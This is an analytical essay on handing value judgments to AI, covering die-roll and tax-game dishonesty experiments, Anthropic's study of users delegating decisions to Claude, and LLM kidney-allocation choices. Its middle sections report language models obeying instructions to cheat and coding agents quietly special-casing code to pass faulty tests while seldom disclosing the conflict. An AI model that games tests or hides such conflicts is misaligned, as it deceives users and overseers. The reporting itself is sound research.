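Christiano's warning about measurable goals applies to contracts too. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to invent faults. An assistant whose developers reward it for empty inboxes might similarly archive too many emails. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude from economic research on this problem that it can be better to reward the measurable part of a task less, or not at all, so that the delegate doesn't neglect the rest.

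Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous and to question it or seek a person's approval. They borrow the term *zone of indifference* from research on organisations, where it means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. For current AI systems, this range includes nearly everything that the safety filters allow. A small misunderstanding can therefore be passed along a whole chain of agents as each delegates work to the next.

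Some principals would rather not be asked. Parties to a contract sometimes leave a term vague on purpose, and a vague order may suit someone who would prefer not to know how the delegate gets results, especially as people are more likely to cheat when they delegate to AI, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*

### Choices in which neither option is better

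Norms may give no answer because people haven't yet agreed on one. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks there is sometimes a deeper reason. In *Hard Choices*, she describes a hard choice as one where each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall.

Someone might taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, for example, and find neither tastier. If the two were equally tasty, improving the pie with a spoonful of whipped cream would make it tastier than the sorbet. But the person may still find neither tastier, in which case the original desserts were not equally tasty. Chang concludes that they were *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

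She argues that ignorance doesn't explain such cases, since people know how food tastes to them. The lack of a common unit doesn't explain them either. No unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, but it is easy to see which adds more to a person's life.

The whipped-cream test also applies to the two thresholds. Suppose an official knows that the lower threshold would find 60 more children but cause 140 more needless visits, and after careful thought considers neither policy better. If the policies were exactly equal, sparing one family a needless visit under the lower threshold would make it the better policy. Few officials would think one fewer visit settled the matter. The formula can't represent this attitude, because it makes the two policies exactly equal when a missed child is 2⅓ times as bad as a needless visit and ranks one above the other at every other ratio.

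In *Human in the Loop!* Chang argues that hard choices call for a special response. If people are merely uncertain which option is better, or if a vague word causes the difficulty, they may toss a coin. She thinks the options themselves never justify a coin toss in a hard choice. People can instead *commit* to an option, which gives them a new reason to choose it. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* illustrates this with a person for whom Tom, Dick and Harry are on a par as partners, and who makes Harry the best choice by committing to him. People can also drift into a relationship without committing to it. Chang thinks machines will never be able to commit.

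Social media algorithms already choose the news people see, and banks' algorithms have long determined who gets a mortgage, so Chang considers it unrealistic to ban such uses and limit machines to giving advice. She proposes designing machines that recognise hard choices and hand them to people. An assistant that finds invitations to a sister's concert and an old friend's farewell dinner on the same evening should show the user both, however well it can predict which one they would choose. Chang told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026) that a machine distorts the value of options that are on a par if it ranks them, and that doing so on a large scale amounts to misalignment.

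Current agents may be unable to do what she asks. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that agents which optimise for several objectives at once cannot recognise when options lack a common measure, and doubts that human supervision, the usual remedy, is enough. An agent that mistakes a hard choice for an easy one won't ask its user about it, so the user would have to check every choice to find the hard ones.

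Chang's proposal is also easier to apply to a person than to a county. If each supervisor made a personal commitment on each call, similar families would receive different treatment. Officials could instead commit on the county's behalf by publicly adopting a threshold and standing by the priorities it reveals. A machine could then apply the threshold without making a hard choice.

Other philosophers reject Chang's account. John Broome, for instance, thinks that in such cases it is indeterminate which option is better. Chang herself says that people may resolve an indeterminate choice arbitrarily, so if Broome is right, there is less reason to object when a machine does it for them.

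### Keeping the machine a tool

Two people can hand over very different amounts of judgment on the same question, depending on how they use a language model. In *From delegation to moral abdication*, Mühlhoff (2026) therefore classifies uses of these models by the instructions people give them. The two dimensions are how much judgment the user delegates and how much control the user keeps over the knowledge the model draws on.

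Automated grading is one of Mühlhoff's two case studies. A teacher who gives a model the reading list and asks which essays fail to cite it delegates little judgment and knows what the model is working from. If the teacher instead asks what grade each essay deserves, the model makes the main judgment, and the teacher can't tell which standards of good writing it applies. The teacher types both requests into the same box, and Mühlhoff warns that the design of an interface, and the way an institution describes it, can hide how much judgment people have delegated.

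The two dimensions can vary independently. A user who tells an assistant to sort out an inbox delegates a great deal of judgment but keeps a fair amount of control over the knowledge, since most of it is in the user's own messages. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner may give up control over both the judgment and the knowledge, because much of the answer comes from training data that the user can't inspect.

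Mühlhoff considers using a language model defensible only if the model remains a tool. Users must control the underlying knowledge, judge independently, and be able to justify and take responsibility for the decision. Otherwise, delegation may become "moral abdication". In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), a software engineer who is happy to take suggestions from a model sets a similar condition: "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision."

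*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) applies a related distinction to public debate. People who use a model as a tool keep the authority to decide what counts as a good reason. Someone who tries to win an argument with a model about a contested question is treating it as a participant rather than a tool.

Mühlhoff's norm is about language models, but it could also guide the use of a risk score. The score is a tool if a supervisor in Allegheny County reads the family's records and can give reasons for a visit without mentioning the score, but the supervisor has abdicated if the only reason is that the screen showed a high-risk label. The boundary therefore depends on what the supervisor does, and the county can't determine that from the software's design.

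The norm can rule out help that people want. Falcone and Castelfranchi think a collaborator differs from a tool because it looks after the principal's interests on its own initiative, and people with 400 unread messages want a collaborator. Read literally, Mühlhoff's conditions wouldn't allow a language model to filter out junk mail, because the user neither judges each message nor knows what the model has learned about junk. Probably nobody would consider letting a model do this a moral abdication. To be workable, the norm needs a way to separate trivial judgments from serious ones.

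### If every task contains values

Some would say that no line can be drawn between carrying out a task and judging values, because every task involves value judgments. Even filing letters by date requires deciding how careful to be. Falcone and Castelfranchi find some openness in any delegation to an autonomous agent, and Rudner's argument applies to every conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. If they are right, people never delegate a task without also delegating some value judgments.

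Douglas accepts Rudner's argument but thinks people can disregard the consequences of an error when the error is extremely unlikely, just as they disregard the danger of meteorites. Other errors, such as those in research on beams of atoms, are harmless outside a narrow field. A task can therefore contain a value judgment so slight that it doesn't matter who makes it.

People can also divide a task and keep the part that matters. WisBlawg's *Most AI Policies Ask the Wrong Question* (2026) points out that a brief for the US Supreme Court consists of dozens of smaller jobs. A law firm might let AI map the case law or retrieve a procedural history, but no firm would let it write the whole brief. A single rule for the whole brief would either block safe uses of AI or allow dangerous ones. Email can be divided the same way, since an assistant can sort receipts on its own but can't answer a friend's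 bad news on its own.

Delegating value judgments is a matter of degree, and researchers have begun to grade it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, counts a topic as value-laden if it involves substantial moral or political judgment, personal identity and relationships, a major life decision, or a choice of priorities among competing values. On its scale, delegation is moderate when, for example, a user asks what to do, typically at least three times in a conversation, and the model recommends specific actions instead of helping the user think. Another example is a user having a model write a dating profile with no real input from the user. The cut-offs are rough, but they allow researchers to compare conversations without first finding an exact boundary.

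The example of the 1,000 reports suggests a more exact measure, which is how much the decision would change if someone else did the weighing. Suppose everyone in the county thinks a missed child is between one and eight times as bad as a needless visit. They would all visit the 100 families with a score of 0.6 and none of the 700 with a score of 0.1. Although 70 children in the second group are at risk, finding them would take 630 needless visits. People would disagree only about the 200 families in the middle. A machine that handled the other 800 reports would be applying values that everyone in the county shares, but to handle those 200 it would have to favor some people's values over others'.

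The county's actual rules are similar in form. They set a default for cases labeled high-risk and another for cases labeled low-risk, and leave those in between to staff discretion. This division is sensible if officials considered the harm from both kinds of mistake when they set the boundaries.

Someone still has to decide which weighings to include, and that is also a value judgment. It is a less demanding one, because people who can't agree on a single ratio may well agree on a range, but it can be abused. If the officials who set the range never consult parents who have been through a needless visit, the machine's part of the work will look more neutral than it is.

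A county deciding which calls need a supervisor's attention, or a user deciding which messages to read, can treat the distinction as a matter of degree. But the law sometimes requires a yes or no, for instance on whether a person or a machine made a decision. Legislators then have to draw a line somewhere, as they do with speed limits, and the line can be useful even if cases just on either side of it hardly differ.

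A measure that covers one decision at a time can still miss effects that build up over many. Suppose an assistant always puts clients slightly ahead of friends. On a given day, this might delay a reply to a friend by a few hours, which few people would consider a moral matter. After three years, the user may have stopped hearing from some of those friends. To notice the pattern, the user would have to check whom the assistant had put first over all that time, and most people never review their inbox that way.

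## What experiments and usage records show about that boundary

To test what happens when people leave more of a decision open, researchers can keep the task the same and change only how people give instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a task in which everyone knows the honest answer. Participants all watched the same ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent per point reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

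Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

| Who reported | What the participant had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | 95% |
| A program that follows rules | Write down which number to report for each side of the die | About 75% |
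| A program that learns from examples | Choose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of past reports | About 50% |
| A program that pursues a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever program the researchers offered them, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern as in the first experiment.

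Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, or being seen that way by others. Turning the dial towards profit lets someone avoid spelling out a lie such as "if the die shows 2, report 6", because the program alters randomly chosen rolls until the total matches the setting. But honesty also fell when participants wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected and which vagueness can't explain. Having a program make the false report seems to make lying easier even when the instruction is plain.

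The size of the drop in honesty on the dial depends partly on how the researchers counted. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who picked a setting at random would have been counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time, close to the observed figure. But random choice would have put only a sixth of the cheaters at the maximum-profit setting, and between a third and a half of them chose it. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. Indifference may therefore explain some of the result but not all of it. Nobody could gain more than 25 cents by lying, but other researchers have found that behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

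The dial is a case of open delegation, but the program adds no values of its own. Participants set the trade-off between truth and money, and the program only finds a way to reach it. They avoid having to look at what their setting means for each roll. The experiment therefore shows a danger on the principal's side of the boundary, which is that people can use the discretion they leave a machine to get a result they would be ashamed to ask for. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-hailing algorithms that companies set to maximise profit. These prompted drivers to move elsewhere so that an artificial shortage would push up fares, a tactic that a manager who sets such a goal never has to request explicitly.

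### Who carries out a dishonest instruction

People now instruct most AI systems in ordinary language, so the researchers also had 390 participants write instructions for the die-roll task, once for a chatbot and once for a person. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. There was no evidence that participants asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the person.

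In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, another 975 people acted as delegates and could earn a bonus for following their instructions. They and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time. When told to cheat as much as possible, people complied in 42 per cent of cases and GPT-4 in 93 per cent. The gap remained when people received the instructions meant for GPT-4 and GPT-4 received those meant for people.

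The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their earnings and pay 35 per cent of the declared amount to the Red Cross. This time people asked for slightly more cheating from a machine, telling it to declare 82.9 per cent of their income on average, compared with 85.0 per cent for a human delegate. Human delegates followed 26 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions, while GPT-4 followed 61 per cent.

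These results support one step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, that human staff act as a check because they can refuse. Many of the human delegates refused to lie for somebody else even though they could lose a bonus by doing so. An organisation that replaces such people with software loses this check without deciding to, because no job description lists refusing to lie as a duty.

Reminders to be honest often failed to stop models from cheating. Köbis and colleagues tested four models with a general appeal to fairness, a specific warning that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition. They put each message either in the operator's background instructions or at the end of the participant's request. GPT-4, the oldest model, usually became honest whichever message it received. The three newer models kept cheating in most cases in the die-roll task unless the prohibition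 came at the end of the request, where a person who wants to cheat is unlikely to put it.

People can also delegate dishonesty by choosing a delegate who has been dishonest before. In a further experiment, participants saw how human and machine delegates had reported earlier die rolls, and they preferred the dishonest ones. They were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. However, in both the die-roll and the tax game, 74 per cent of the participants who had written instructions wanted to do the task themselves in future.

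### What newer agents do when a task cannot be done honestly

The models in these experiments were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which developers released in 2023 and 2024 and have since replaced several times. The closest tests of 2026 models use programming tasks instead of die rolls, and nobody asks the agent to cheat. The agent has to make its code pass a faulty test, which it cannot do honestly. It can either tell the user about the conflict or cheat, usually by adding a special case to the code just to pass the test.

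*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 44 model versions with 60 attempts each. The agents cheated in 64.4 per cent of attempts, but the rate varied widely between models. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, cheated every time and disclosed the conflict in 1.7 per cent of attempts. Claude Sonnet 5, from June, cheated in 80 per cent. Claude Opus 5, released a month later by the same company, cheated in 1.7 per cent and always disclosed the conflict, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Threatening the agent with a shutdown made little difference.

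*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put seven current models into teams where another agent stayed silent or posted an honest or a dishonest message. Two Claude models never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, whatever the other agent wrote. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 45 per cent of cases after an honest message and in 98 per cent after a dishonest one. The way an agent resolves a conflict can therefore depend on another agent in its team that the user never instructed.

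These studies did not repeat the die-roll experiment, so they do not show whether a model that refuses to fake a test result would still obey a person who tells it to misreport a die. They are more informative about gaps in instructions. The user wants working code and a passed test, but has not considered that the two might conflict or said which matters more. The agent can report the conflict and let the user decide, or quietly satisfy the test and make the decision itself. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which also used impossible programming tasks, agents clearly explained the conflict in only 27 per cent of the cases in which they cheated, and in the rest the user would have had no clear sign that there was a decision to make.

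Because models differ, choosing one can also be a value-laden decision. Someone who switched from Claude Sonnet 5 to Claude Opus 5 in July got a model that treated cheating very differently under the same instructions.

### How often people hand value judgments to Claude

Experiments show what people do when researchers give them a choice, but not how often they hand over judgments in daily life. *Who's in Charge?* provides the largest measurement of this so far. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two are from Anthropic. They used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, and did not read the conversations themselves.

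A filter first removed conversations in which the question hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, as well as those in which users had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remainder from "none" to "severe" on several scales. One covers handing over value judgments and another covers handing over value-laden actions, such as what to write to a partner. At "none", Claude helps users work out what they value, or assists only with technical and low-stakes tasks. Anthropic gives the approximate frequency of the other levels:

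| Level | Value judgments | Value-laden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | User occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values: 1 in 70 conversations | User asks for direction on minor decisions: 1 in 47 |
| Moderate | User regularly lets Claude judge right and wrong: 1 in 210 | User hands over some significant decisions: 1 in 113 |
| Severe | User leaves moral judgment to Claude systematically: 1 in 2,100 | User hands over many decisions in different areas of life: 1 in 6,000 |

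Across the three levels, people handed over at least a little of a value judgment in about 2 per cent of conversations, and at least a little of a value-laden action in about 3 per cent. Severe cases are rare, but if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 2,100 means about 48,000 cases a day. Severe cases for actions may seem rare partly because Claude rated each conversation separately. Someone who lets a chatbot run their whole life may spread those decisions over dozens of conversations that each look moderate.

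The overall rates also include programming, which accounts for about 40 per cent of use. Roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle reached at least a moderate level on one of the scales, including one for distorted beliefs about reality, compared with about 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software. People are therefore many times more likely to hand Claude a decision about a partner than the average suggests.

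The software also summarised groups of similar conversations. In one group, users let Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, including the emojis, and decide how many hours they should wait before replying. They sent the texts with little or no change and came back for the next one. In another group, Claude judged users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, without asking what the users thought a relationship should be like. In the conversations about value judgments, almost all users asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and few argued with the answer. Anthropic concludes that users gave up the judgment voluntarily and that Claude went along when it could have asked for their own view.

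### Why no distorted value judgments turned up

These ratings measure what *Who's in Charge?* calls *disempowerment potential*, the chance that a conversation moves a person away from their own values, rather than whether it did. The paper compares this to a visit to the doctor, who controls the prescriptions and knows far more than the patient. The doctor could influence the patient a great deal, but a patient whose doctor respects their wishes loses nothing. Similarly, a user who asks Claude whether to leave a partner and gets a firm yes counts towards the total even if leaving fits the user's own values.

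The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270, people seemed to have acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a message Claude had drafted and regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". Signs that users had adopted false beliefs were more common, at 0.048 per cent. The researchers detected no case in which a user's value judgments had become distorted.

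That zero is weak evidence, because the method could find such a case only if the user recognised the problem and told Claude about it in the same conversation. People who regret a message usually learn quickly that it went badly, but no similar event alerts them to a shift in their values. Someone who gradually comes to value loyalty less and self-protection more, because Claude kept weighing them that way, will judge the change by their new values and may well approve of it. The paper compares this with people who "lose themselves" in a relationship and notice only years later.

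Another reason not to read the zero as absence is that the same method did pick up signs of distorted value judgments in a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, since the paper gives the average rating for conversations with such signs. These signs do not prove that anyone's values shifted, and the software that rated the conversations sometimes misclassified them. More than 95 per cent of its ratings came within one level of a human's, but one level is a large margin on a four-level scale. To find out whether people's values shift, researchers would have to question the same people before and after months of use, preferably alongside a comparison group.

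### High ratings and a rising trend

Users can give a conversation with Claude a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was above average when a conversation had at least moderate disempowerment potential, whether that potential concerned value judgments, actions or beliefs. It fell below average when there were signs that users had actually made misguided value judgments or taken misguided actions, but users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favorably.

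A person in difficulty may want a firm verdict, and some of those verdicts will have been good advice. But developers train models partly on what people prefer, so if people like being told what to do in the moment, models could learn to tell them. The researchers tested this with 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a judgment. They had a *preference model*, a program that scores answers during training, choose among up to 32 answers to each prompt. The answers it scored highest were about as likely to take over the judgment as answers picked without it. On this evidence, the training neither encourages the behaviour much nor discourages it, and the behaviour continues as long as users ask for it.

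The rated conversations also go back further than ordinary ones, which Anthropic keeps for a limited time. The researchers analysed over 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with at least moderate potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. People discussed more personal subjects over the year, but the share also rose within those subjects, so the change of topic does not fully explain the rise.

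Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise, but the increase took several months, which a new model alone would not explain. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. Their behaviour may also have hardly changed, and only the sample did. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people click a button to complain about them, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the sample. The trend is therefore a reason to keep measuring, but it is weak evidence that people in general hand over more decisions than they used to. It also ends before the release of any model now in use.

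### The limits that users set around an agent

People who use an AI agent have to decide what it may do while they are away, which makes their side of the boundary easier to observe. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from the end of January to late April 2026 and used a language model to find and label 73,093 first-person accounts. Each label recorded the value at stake, the part of the agent it concerned, and whether the user's experience lived up to that value.

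"Value" here means anything a person considers important, so the list includes affordability alongside privacy and accountability. Five values made up 70.8 per cent of the posts. Autonomy and dependability were the most common, at just under 20 per cent each, followed by affordability, careful use of resources, and usability for everyone.

Many of these values concerned the conditions that users set around a *run*, the stretch of work between an instruction and its result. Of the posts about cost, 54 per cent concerned how the agent used up its allowance, compared with 13 per cent of all posts. Of the posts about security and privacy, 47 per cent concerned what the agent could reach, compared with 8 per cent of all posts. Posts about being able to review the agent's work focused on its records and on the points at which it had to ask for approval. One user had the agent contact strangers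 on their behalf under one standing rule, "nothing sends without a human". Another put the agent on a rented server so that it could not access their files.

Users did discuss the agent's work. The underlying language model was the most common single topic, at 26 per cent of posts, and it was the main subject of posts about dependability and autonomy. Cost, access, installation, records and approval together made up about 38 per cent.

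The agent lived up to the value at stake least often in posts about the burdens of delegating. It did so 68 per cent of the time in posts about whether it got the job done, but 35 per cent in posts about the resources it consumed, 29 per cent in posts about the work of supervising it and 11 per cent in posts about exposure to risk. One user discovered that the agent was running up charges 48 times a day just to check whether it had anything to do. Users complained more about having to answer the agent mid-run, especially about something they had already approved, than about being unable to watch it. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend spending limits that an agent cannot exceed, narrow access by default, and approvals that last.

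Enthusiasts wrote these posts in the first months of a new product, and a few prolific writers could account for many of them. Each post was also assigned only one value, so a user who cared about both cost and privacy appears under one heading. Still, the pattern is plausible as a description of what people think about when they set up an agent, though it omits whom the agent should put first. A spending cap or a rule about sending limits the damage an agent can do but doesn't set that priority. An email assistant that needs approval to send anything still decides which messages its user sees at the top of the list. Within the limits users set, the model's own leanings shape such decisions.

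### Which values fill the gap

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) measured such leanings by asking nine language models to choose between two patients who needed the same kidney, with no guidance on what should count. The scenarios came from earlier studies of people without specified medical training, so the researchers could compare the models' answers with people's. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, reports that they presented the work at a conference on fairness and accountability in June 2026, but the models date from 2024 and 2025.

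When the patients differed in only one respect, the models mostly chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker to receive the kidney, as people did. But people favoured patients with dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku consistently chose the patient with fewer. The models' choices differed more from people's when the considerations conflicted. In a comparison of eight types of patient, the 289 human participants generally gave age more weight than drinking, but might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had also had cancer. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, however old or ill.

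For such a model, no amount of one consideration can make up for a little of another, so it isn't weighing them. Nobody had asked for that rule, though anyone who wanted it could have written it in a sentence. In scenarios that divide people, the models also tended to give more weight than people did to the years a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards, and less to how long someone had been waiting. The models agreed with people in cases where almost everybody agreed, so testing them only on those cases would have revealed none of this.

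The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. Across 14 choices, 17 per cent of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent of the models' answers, depending on the model. Part of this difference arises because the human figure comes from many people who disagree, while each model's figure comes from one system answering 60 times. A single person asked 60 times might be just as consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that this is the relevant comparison where people repeatedly put such questions to a single system. One benefit of uniformity is that two patients in the same position get the same answer. However, a patient whom the model's rule disfavours can't hope for a different answer from another hospital that uses the same model.

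The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in many kinds of cases, but the models almost never did. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" changed little. Chang would want a machine to hand a hard choice to a person rather than toss a coin. But a model that rarely selects even the reworded options shows little sign of identifying the choice as hard.

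Developers can change these leanings if they know whose values they want. The researchers trained four small models further on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. After training, the best of them, Qwen-3-14B, matched people's choices 77 per cent of the time, up from 58 per cent and about as often as a simple statistical model built from the same decisions. Teaching the models when to choose the coin was harder. They began to choose it, but more than 60 per cent of those choices were in cases where the person had decided, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had chosen the coin.

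All of these results are answers to written questions, and a model may not do what it says it would. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, the models' stated willingness to take shortcuts was only weakly related to how often they cheated, though five models are too few to be sure. A hospital that wanted to know how an agent would rank patients would have to watch it rank them, including in cases where the hospital's own doctors disagree.

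## Whether people want machines to make moral decisions

People who let a chatbot write their romantic messages seem content to leave some moral judgment to a machine. Yet people tend to disapprove when psychologists describe such arrangements and ask for their opinion. The best-known evidence of this disapproval is in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), which reports nine studies run years before the release of ChatGPT.

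In the first study, about 240 Americans and Canadians read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and half that a computer program would. They rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. The human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80. In a second study, about parole decisions, a committee of experts and community representatives averaged 3.42 and a supercomputer 1.80.

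People might object only because they expect a machine to decide badly, so in later studies Bigman and Gray told participants how the decisions turned out. In one story, a car has injured a child and nobody can reach his parents. An operation could save him from paralysis but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him. Either a doctor or a computer decides to operate, and the child dies. Participants rated the computer's role lower than the doctor's (1.91 against 2.81). The aversion also persisted in stories that ended well.

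Bigman and Gray argue that people object because they expect a moral decision-maker to have a complete mind, one that can both think and feel. Participants rated the parole computer 2.73 out of 5 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, and these low ratings statistically accounted for part of their objection. The wording of some stories encouraged low ratings, as when the medical computer was described as "totally lacking in emotional compassion". But the parole story had no such description, and the gap there was wider.

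Participants objected less when the machine only gave advice. Describing it as more capable of feeling did not reduce their objections, and describing it as more expert did so only when Bigman and Gray made the difference in expertise very plain. But participants were judging who should make decisions about strangers, and had no decision of their own to make.

### A real choice and a way out of it

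In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave participants a decision that they could make themselves or delegate. Participants could have the researchers donate $5 to buy one child a mosquito net, or $7 to give seven children vitamin A. Both donations reduce the risk of death for children under five. The net was the default, and participants had 20 seconds to switch. About one choice in ten led to a real donation, and participants' pay did not depend on their choices.

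Before choosing a charity, participants could delegate the decision. Half could delegate it to an AI they were told nothing about, and half to another participant, whose choice the researchers would copy. Those who delegated would never find out which charity got the money.

| Participants | Delegated to the AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| First study: 800 people, mostly students | 17% | 6.75% |
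| Second study: about 4,800 people in Germany and the US | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| Second study, real donation only | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Second study, imaginary donation only | 25.9% | 20.7% |

Some participants might have avoided the human delegate because they didn't want to burden a stranger. Hüholt and Szech tested this with another 592 Americans, some of whom read that the other person had already chosen and would not have to do anything. About 11 per cent delegated to a person whether or not they read this, compared with 18.6 per cent who delegated to the AI.

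Large majorities in every group kept the decision, so the experiment shows that people prefer an unknown AI to an unknown person, but much prefer to decide for themselves. This falls short of reversing Bigman and Gray's result. The preference for the AI over another person is still odd, because Hüholt and Szech had trained the AI to imitate participants who decided for themselves, the same people whom others were reluctant to rely on.

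People who found the choice hard were more likely to delegate it. In the second study, 41 per cent of those who called it very difficult delegated, compared with 16.8 per cent of those who called it very easy. This counts against the idea that people delegated because they didn't care which charity got the money.

### What changed when the stakes were real

Hüholt and Szech suspected that people delegate to escape responsibility. If so, people should delegate more when a donation is real, because an imaginary one carries hardly any responsibility. When the donation was real, delegation to the AI rose by about four percentage points, but delegation to a human fell by nearly five. Hüholt and Szech had not predicted the fall. They suggest that people deciding whether to let a human make a real donation for them may think, "if a human decides, it should be me".

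The researchers also suspected that people exaggerate how capable the AI is in order to excuse using it. All participants in the second study rated, from 1 to 5, how well AI can make such decisions. Among people who could delegate to the AI, the average was 2.63 when the donation was imaginary and 2.81 when it was real. Among people who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. Because participants were randomly assigned to each version, the difference between 2.63 and 2.81 probably comes from whether the donation was real rather than from differences between the people in each group.

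The difference is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the real donation would give the higher rating about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. Even the higher average is below the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant still doubted that AI was good at this.

The ratings could also have a cause other than self-excuse. Even when the donation was imaginary, they were 0.16 higher among people who could delegate it to the AI than among people who could delegate it to a human, a difference nearly as large as the one real stakes made. Perhaps guilt played no part, and participants took the offer to delegate as a sign that the researchers thought the AI could do the job, and gave that sign more weight when real money depended on it.

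The two versions also differed in how much effort delegating saved. Participants with an imaginary donation only said whether they would delegate and never had to choose a charity, but when the donation was real, delegating spared them the choice and the countdown. A wish to save effort could explain why more people used the AI in the real version, but not why fewer used the human delegate.

### A reason or a justification

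In the first study, Hüholt and Szech asked people to explain their choice in their own words. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44 per cent wrote that it would make a better decision, and 19 per cent wrote that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of those who delegated to a person, 4 per cent expected a better decision and 44 per cent wanted to hand over responsibility.

These answers appear to contradict the idea that people use AI to shift blame. Each kind of delegate was available to 400 participants, of whom 68 chose the AI and 27 chose the person. About 13 of the 68 and 12 of the 27 mentioned responsibility, so nearly the same number in each group openly wanted to be rid of it. The AI attracted about 40 more delegators, and the expectation of a better decision is the only answer common enough to account for most of them. About 30 people who chose the AI gave that reason, compared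 with one who chose the person.

Two explanations fit the answers of these additional people. They may have believed that the AI would choose better, or they may have wanted to avoid the choice all along and needed a respectable excuse. A random stranger doesn't provide that excuse, because there is no reason to think a stranger knows better.

Hüholt and Szech lean towards the view that people delegate to shed responsibility, not because they think the AI decides better. Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked, so they had little basis for thinking it better. In the second study, where people ticked reasons from a list, they more often admitted to shedding responsibility when the donation was imaginary and the admission had no consequences. Hüholt and Szech therefore treat the answers as evidence of how people rationalise delegation rather than why they delegate. Delegators also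 felt less responsible than people who decided for themselves, by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale with a human delegate and a full point with the AI. But people who feel less responsible to begin with may be more willing to delegate.

Whether people ask how an AI reached a decision may indicate whether they want the best decision or an excuse. In *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, Hüholt (2026) showed participants an AI making either a moral decision, similar to choosing whom a runaway trolley should hit, or a neutral one, and then offered them an explanation. Most wanted to read it. Those who were keen to protect their existing views were less interested, especially when the AI had disagreed with them. The general interest suggests that many people care about the quality of a machine's moral decisions, though these participants had not delegated anything and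 so had nothing to excuse.

Both accounts can also be true of the same person, who can sincerely believe that the AI will choose better and hold that belief partly because it is convenient. Researchers could separate the two accounts by telling participants that the AI only copies other people's choices. Anyone who delegated because they expected a better decision should then lose interest in delegating.

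### When the decider has money to gain

The blame-shifting explanation fits the evidence better when people can profit from the decision. In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, an experiment from New York University, participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient who had no say. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Although this made the experiment much longer, about 35 per cent chose it, and they gave significantly less than the others did.

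People who generally care about others involved ChatGPT more often than selfish people did, which by itself should have led to larger gifts. Tontrup and Sprigman reason that such people feel worse about keeping the money and so benefit more from sharing the blame. Participants who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to involve it.

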